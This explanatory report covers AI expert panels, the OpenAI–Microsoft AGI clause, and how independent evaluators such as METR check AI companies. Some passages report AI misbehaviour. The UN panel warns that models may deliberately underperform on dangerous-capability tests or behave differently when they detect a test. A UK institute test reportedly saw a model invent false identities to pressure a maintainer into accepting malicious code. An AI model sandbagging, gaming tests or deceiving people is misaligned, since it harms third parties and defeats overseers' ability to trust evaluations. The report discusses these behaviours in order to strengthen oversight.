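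Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. This is a sensitive subject because four of the 40 have their main jobs at big American technology companies, as Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. States can have interests too, and Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

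The panel's first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out four months after its first meeting. The panel found that AI capabilities were still improving and might be improving faster. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The panel also listed remaining weaknesses, including factual errors and difficulty with long, multi-step projects and work in the physical world. In the introduction, it mentioned AGI only as one of the labels people have attached to a changing technology.

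A legislator could check a claim about current systems against these findings if they were recent enough. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% on the same exam for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, which may account for part of the rise. The panel's outlook is less useful. The panel expects "self-improving agents" in the "long-term" but gives no date or probability, so nobody can score the forecast.

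Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the panel had not published its members' declarations of interest. The panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. They added that none of this was evidence of improper influence. The website that published their article disclosed at the end that it has also received money from the Omidyar Network.

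Tucker and colleagues also thought that the panel had smoothed over disagreement that it has a mandate to document. The panel calls its report a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. It does set out conflicting evidence on jobs, including a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young Americans in the most exposed occupations and almost no effect in Denmark. But the criticism is partly fair, because readers can't tell which conclusions divided the members or how many dissented.

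The panel has no right to see unpublished company data. It acknowledges that even government experts mostly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share". Tucker and colleagues object that the panel relies on such evidence for its own findings on capabilities. The objection is slightly overstated, because one of their examples, the growing length of tasks that AI can complete, comes from METR, which is not a developer. But METR also depends on companies for access to unreleased models.

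A minister should not treat agreement between the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report as agreement between two independent sources. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the report for several of its claims.

### The EU panel and its alerts

The EU's AI Act gives its scientific panel a more direct role. The European Commission selects up to 60 experts, who must be independent of every AI provider and publicly declare their interests. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It can also send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the Act's "systemic risk" category. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer or have the model tested.

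The panel can send an alert at any time, without waiting for an annual report. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf, which neither of the other two bodies can do. But the Commission can refuse, and the panel may have to form its first suspicions from public information. An alert must give reasons, and members who disagree about a risk still have to decide whether to send one, whereas in a survey of the evidence they could describe both views.

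The Act covers models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks. This is a much lower bar than most definitions of AGI, a term the Act avoids. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and also lets the Commission consider benchmark results and the number of users. The panel's experts can therefore make legally significant judgments about a model's capabilities without agreeing on what intelligence is.

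### Is climate science a good model?

People who propose scientific panels for AI often point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports most governments accept as a summary of the science.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | Conflicts of interest | Pace | Access to company data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The UK chose the chair, and governments nominate advisers | Prints contributors' employers | Yearly, with shorter updates | What companies share |
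| UN panel | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | Members disclose, but the panel had published no declarations by July 2026 | Yearly, with briefs | What companies share |
| EU panel | The European Commission | Public declarations, no ties to AI providers | Alerts at any time | Can ask the Commission to request it |
| IPCC | Its elected scientific leadership, mostly from governments' nominees | A standing committee reviews confidential disclosures | Six to seven years | Seldom needs it |

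AI changes much faster than the climate, so assessments of it go out of date sooner. The planet warms by roughly a quarter of a degree Celsius per decade, so a careful climate assessment stays useful for years. The UN's AI panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows between three and eight times in a year, and would grow more than 2,000 times over one IPCC cycle of six and a half years if the trend lasted that long. Even yearly reports therefore can't keep up with what the best models can do, and the UN panel's next one is due only in time for a meeting in May 2027, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded.

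Access to evidence is probably a bigger difference. Many countries measure temperatures and publish the results, whereas AI developers own their models, decide who may test them and keep many of the results private. The UN panel adds that some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, a problem that climate scientists do not face.

The IPCC is slow partly because governments approve its summary line by line. This approval process invites political pressure, but a government can't easily dismiss a sentence it has approved. The UN panel's findings, by contrast, need no approval from the UN or from governments, and the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) statement calls the panel's freedom from outside pressure "critical". Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of developing countries, warns that a panel with no link to governments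 can become irrelevant to them.

AI panels could adopt the IPCC's terms for probability without following its timetable. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. If the UN panel had said that self-improving agents were "likely by 2035", governments could have planned around the statement and eventually checked it. The panel could also keep its annual reports for questions whose answers change slowly and cover current capabilities in its shorter briefs, though the briefs get less scientific scrutiny.

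### The AGI clause

None of these bodies has the job of deciding whether AGI has arrived, but an expert panel had that job for six months under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the arrangement changed.

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which is far too vague for a contract with billions of dollars at stake. OpenAI's own board was to decide when the company had met that definition.

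In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI the year before. OpenAI would have achieved it once its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it is a poor measure of it. Apple makes about $100 billion in profit a year without AGI, while a general system that its owner gave away free would never qualify. Because the definition referred to profits that the systems could generate, the companies could still have disagreed about profit forecasts.

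In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The companies did not announce who would choose the panel, what test it would use or what evidence it would see.

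This was still an improvement, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, so neither could be trusted to judge the question alone. However, only OpenAI could start the process, so it could choose the moment that suited it best.

The panel apparently never had a declaration to judge. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced a new agreement, under which it would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost its exclusive rights. Willison and The Verge concluded from the wording that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI said the change would give both companies more predictability, which is plausible because it is hard to plan around a contract that depends on an undefined event.

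Four months later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of the "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Under the October terms, Microsoft's lawyers would presumably have asked whether this counted as a declaration, and the panel might have had to meet. By September the companies had removed the clause, so the remark had no such consequence. This doesn't show that they removed it so that Brockman could say this, but removing it made the claim much less risky to make.

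### Could a panel certify AGI?

The same system can be AGI under one definition and not under another, so a panel could certify only that a system meets a written definition with a cut-off. Without such a definition, whoever appointed the panel could largely settle the answer in advance by choosing its members, much as the choice of Lighthill largely settled the outcome of his review.

Suppose a panel accepts the definition in OpenAI's charter and draws 200 tasks at random from the work people are paid to do, with better-paid work more likely to be chosen. The system outperforms competent workers on 110 of them, or 55%. The standard error is 3.5 percentage points (√(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.035), so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 48% to 62%. The panel would need the same 55% result on about 400 tasks before it could say that the system does better at "most" work.

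Such a trial would not be especially expensive. If five people each spent eight hours on every one of the 400 tasks, they would work 16,000 hours, which would cost $1.6 million at $100 an hour. That is very little compared with what depended on the clause. The sample would leave out jobs that take months, and physical work would cost more to test. But Microsoft and OpenAI could have afforded a serious attempt, so the main difficulty was agreeing on what to test.

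A positive verdict would also need to be quoted in full. Other people can check a finding such as "The system outperformed competent workers on most of a sample of paid tasks lasting up to a day". Journalists would probably shorten it to "Experts confirm AGI", as they shortened Astra's scores, and the panel's authority would then support a much broader claim than the panel had made.

### Certifying narrower abilities

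Regulators have long certified machines for particular jobs. Lighthill's report mentions an automatic landing system for large aircraft, which Britain's Air Registration Board approved after demanding proof that it would fail less than once in ten million times. The board did not have to decide whether the system was intelligent or could fly as well as a pilot in every situation.

Testers couldn't have proved that failure rate just by counting landings, because they need about 3/*p* successes in a row to be 95% confident that a failure rate is below *p*, which here means 30 million landings. The makers must have relied partly on analysing how each component could fail. Engineers can't yet analyse a large language model this way, so a panel has to rely mostly on trials. About 3,000 flawless runs would support a claim that a model fails at a task less than once in 1,000 attempts, provided the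 trials resemble its real use.

Narrow certificates would suit a law that ties duties to specific abilities instead of AGI. A panel could confirm that a model can break into a typical company network and reject a claim that it can do most of the work in a particular occupation, without contradicting itself. Lawmakers might still omit an important ability. ALPAC's sponsors, for example, asked only about their own translation needs, and its members never considered the translation of weather forecasts.

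A developer may want its model to pass or fail a test, depending on the consequences. Under the AGI clause, OpenAI would have gained if its system had passed. A developer gains from a fail if a pass would bring its model under stricter rules. The UN panel warns that a model could deliberately do worse on tests of dangerous abilities, with or without instructions to do so. A panel that certifies that a model lacks such an ability should state how hard the testers tried to bring it out, which tools they gave the model, and when the certificate expires.

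## What makes an outside evaluation of an AI company independent?

An expert panel can certify only the models that a developer lets it test, and the developer may already be using stronger ones, as OpenAI was when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Outsiders also can't see how a company uses its own models. AI developers have large numbers of agents doing research, and customers can't tell how well the developer supervises them. METR, the non-profit that ran the trials of programmers' productivity, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors these agents. They found weaknesses, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

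The speed of research is probably the hardest thing to judge from outside, because companies choose when to release models and never release some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could explain their recent improvement as a single jump. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Including recent unreleased models raises an earlier estimate of the company's speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9, and makes a lasting acceleration more plausible.

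### Five parts of independence

A developer can influence an evaluation in five ways. It can pay for the work, so the evaluator needs to please it to get the next contract. It can control access to the models and records. It can choose the questions and favor ones it expects to do well on. It can decide what the evaluator may publish. And it can retaliate by suing the evaluator, closing its account or refusing to cooperate again.

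Britain and the United States have set up their own bodies to test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute opened in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department. Both test some models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. The table compares them with METR and with academics who test AI systems.

| | METR | UK institute | US center | Academics |
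|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Donations, plus free use of developers' models | Taxes | Taxes | Universities and grants, sometimes with a developer's credits |
| Access | Deep, by agreement | Some unreleased models, by agreement | Some unreleased models, by agreement | Mostly public models |
| Choice of question | Its own, though a developer can refuse data | Its own, within the government's priorities | Its own, within the government's priorities | Free |
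| Right to publish | Its conclusions, but a developer can redact evidence | Yes, but it holds back sensitive details | Yes, but it holds back sensitive details | Free, if the test was lawful |
| Protection from retaliation | Weak, because a developer can end its access | Safe budget, but a developer can end its access | Safe budget, but a developer can end its access | Weak, because a developer can close accounts |

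Outside testers need the developer's permission for the fullest access, and they see the least when they work without it. ARC Prize, which runs its own puzzles on models that developers offer it, is closer in this respect to the academics than to METR. As long as developers can choose whether to grant access, an evaluator can usually get more of it only by depending more on the company.

Public funding means an evaluator doesn't have to rely on AI companies for money, but it makes the evaluator depend on a government with its own interests. Ministers who hope that AI companies will invest in Britain may not welcome an embarrassing report on one of them. The US Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business, which is a reason for a little caution about its center's 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The evaluation found that DeepSeek's models were behind American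 ones. That may well be right, and anyone can repeat many of the tests because DeepSeek publishes its models.

Evaluators also work with one another. METR is a partner of the UK institute, belongs to a consortium run by the US center's parent agency, and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. This spreads scarce skills, but if all four give a minister the same view, they may all have got it from METR.

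### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed example so far of an outsider checking a claim about research speed. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

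METR published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. A gain of 10 points a year, for example, would have become 19.

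| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR thought most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects what the benchmark data can show. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the change.

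METR then had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher described trying many more ideas, including experiments that people used to skip because they took a day or two to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

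In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, tries to reconcile this with a doubling in the overall pace of progress. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. Only progress in methods sped up, so it must have more than doubled, and Cotra estimates that it rose by a factor of two to three. If finding new methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, progress grows with the square root of labour. Labour must then have become four to nine times as productive (2² to 3²), and perhaps ten times by now, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

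That is close to the staff's 12, but the match is weak evidence for either number. Cotra's assumptions could easily give 4 or 20, and staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat channel. METR's own trial in early 2025 showed that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's public risk report in August had already said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa. METR could read the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

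The public sentence was true of that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But most readers would have imagined perhaps 1.3 or 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Even a careful reader of the public report could not have discovered how close the figure was to 2. The wording was also unusual for an AI company, because it made progress sound slower than the company's own figures implied.

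In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It disagreed about whether those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they had.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation plausibly explains the increase. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock market prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. On 9 November, in the technical report for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not think this model met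 the threshold but was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that the company had met it.

Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements are compatible. One is about a single model, and the other rests on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The filing is therefore partly a forecast. Legislators should not quote it as proof that AI has already doubled the speed of research, and should instead quote METR's estimate with its range.

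METR's estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold on observed progress either, though Cotra thinks it has. METR compared the past year with an average rate, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which is presumably higher. METR also measured well-specified tasks, whereas the policy concerns overall capabilities. A true figure of 1.9 on METR's scale could be somewhat lower on the policy's scale, or higher if the redacted evidence is as strong as METR implies.

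### What readers could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and list what was missing, which included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can therefore check the benchmark trend, but they can't check METR's reasons for thinking AI caused most of it. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

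An Associated Press report, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year ago. The summary left out the words "well-specified tasks" and METR's range. When most of the evidence is missing, readers have little besides such qualifications by which to judge how reliable a number is.

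METR's other work at the companies met fewer obstacles. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, nobody had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Companies seem more willing to reveal how their agents misbehave than how fast their research is going, which is more valuable to a competitor.

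Anthropic also narrowed the autumn study while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders can't tell whether the result would have embarrassed the company. An evaluator with a legal right to the figures could have continued the check.

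### The September offers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, with access like an employee's. Under Amodei's proposal, the evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also supported the idea.

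The AI Evaluator Forum replied on 18 September with a letter setting conditions. The forum is a coalition that includes METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI. Dozens of people signed, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists in the field. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter asked for:

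- the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as the company's own risk assessors;
- direct access to the board;
- freedom to publish the results;
- protection from retaliation;
- several evaluators in each company, with different specialities and points of view.

These cover most of the five parts of independence, but the forum's members would do much of the work, so they too have an interest in them.

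Anthropic began giving six METR staff this kind of access in October. They have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the article's headline. It can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), so METR can always publish its verdict but may have to leave out the reasons for it.

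The condition about retaliation is furthest from being met. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic has done more about the request for several evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It also mentions talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face.

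### What the law provides

All of this is voluntary in the United States. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president said that the government had reviewed the model and asked for no changes. Constantin points out that the review framework is optional and expressly disclaims "preclearance", meaning official permission to release a model. A company can therefore truthfully say that the government raised no objection even if officials didn't find the model safe and couldn't have stopped its release. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with external evaluators, but breaking that pledge could hurt only their reputations and wouldn't lead to a fine.

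The European Union has more power, but it can evaluate a model only once the model is on the market. A model that a company keeps for its own researchers would probably escape evaluation. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and require access to the model, including its source code. A warning from the EU's scientific panel can trigger an evaluation. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

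California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of models, but only through written disclosures. The largest developers must send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also publish the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess each new frontier model, but they can comply by stating that no outsider took part. They may not punish employees who report serious dangers. An earlier California bill would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York has passed a similar transparency law, which takes effect in January 2027.

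Academics need a different kind of protection. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it, and the terms of service usually forbid such requests. The developer can then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which developers would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for research done in good faith and in line with disclosure rules. More than 350 people signed a letter in support.

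Developers object that criminals would call themselves researchers. Under the proposal, universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants in advance, and a developer could still act against anyone who broke the rules. A law would protect researchers better than a voluntary promise, which leaves the developer to decide who acted in good faith. In October 2024 US officials rejected a request to exempt this kind of research from the part of copyright law that bans breaking digital locks, partly because they thought the researchers' main problem was companies' terms of service. The EU's code of practice goes further than American law here. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to give some outside evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them for good-faith testing.

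### Has METR been captured?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and its staff share a research centre with some of those people. Gyges notes that the rules for accountants would normally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can end its access at any time.

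In another example, a member of METR's team for the November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, which was the right way to handle it. Such conflicts will happen again because the field is small and the companies pay far more than non-profits.

An evaluator captured by the company it reviews should publish little criticism of that company, but METR has criticized Anthropic repeatedly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that its evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In November, METR said the August report should have been clearer and complained publicly about the redactions. METR's main finding also went against its own expectations,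 if Mowshowitz is right that the team had not expected much acceleration.

A sceptic can reply that METR criticised the evidence both times but still agreed that the risk was low. A captured evaluator would do that, but so would an honest one if the risk really was low. When METR agreed in May, it gave separate grounds, including its own tests of the model. Still, no one has yet seen what happens when METR tells a company not to go ahead.

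Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away. Even so, a 2009 internal review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had often been reluctant to challenge the banks they worked in.

### When the client pays the auditor

Financial audit is the obvious model for checking AI companies, and its history shows the risk of having the client pay. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Companies still pay their auditors, but in 2002 Congress created a board to inspect auditors, barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent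 directors.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a randomised trial with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly record a plant as within the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less.

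A government could copy this for AI by charging developers a levy, paying evaluators from the fund and letting a public body assign evaluators to developers. METR already avoids the simplest conflict by taking no fees. Under Anthropic's own rules, evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a harder case because it also sells services built on Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture is so large that this business may hardly matter to it, but the Andersen partners who dealt with Enron cared about keeping that client even though Andersen was large too.

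The comparison with accounting has another limit. Auditors check accounts against detailed standards, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore thinks that evaluators should for now work more like scientists looking for new evidence than auditors checking someone else's.

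### Secrecy, security and cost

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. This is a serious argument, since a less careful rival might use those details. But it also suits the company, and outsiders can't tell which redactions it justifies.

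Cotra replies that published evidence lets other companies copy good safety practices and lets outside scientists form their own views. It also lets people judge the evaluator. If METR publishes only its verdicts, nobody can distinguish it from a more lenient evaluator that barely examines the evidence. If publication really would be dangerous, a second evaluator could read the full report and say whether it supports the conclusions. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the evidence. Legislators would then know more than the public, and they would need technical staff to interpret the evidence.

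Evaluators can also be a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but calls both incidents near misses. An evaluator that held secrets from four leading developers would be a tempting target for spies. Working on the company's premises and equipment, as METR's six staff do at Anthropic, reduces this danger because the secrets never leave the company. The tests can also cause harm. During a test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm.

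Cost is a weak objection to outside evaluation for the largest companies. METR's autumn study took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly $260,000 at $500,000 per person per year. Anthropic took in about that much every two minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A university laboratory that trains one small model could not afford the same scrutiny, so a law should exempt it, as California's does.

Money can't quickly produce more people who understand both the models and how tests go wrong. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests also ease the shortage, because less experienced staff can rerun them. Governments could also pay for training, although AI companies will keep hiring many of the people who complete it.

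### Models that suspect a test

The UN's AI panel has warned that some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so test results under any of these arrangements may not show how a model behaves elsewhere.

A model that remarks that a scenario looks artificial isn't necessarily being deceptive, since it may behave just as it would have anyway. But good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose testers run 500 scenarios, the model says it suspects a test in 480 of them, and it behaves well in all 500. At most 20 scenarios show what it does when it suspects nothing. Even if it suspected nothing in all 20, the testers can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 14% of such cases. If it had suspicions it didn't express, the evidence is weaker still.

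Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but more capable models will probably be better at recognizing them as tests. Evaluators inside a company can also read records of what its agents did during ordinary work, which gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. The company's own researchers generate an enormous number of these records every day. Customers' conversations would be even more varied, but they are private, so it is easier to start with records of internal use.
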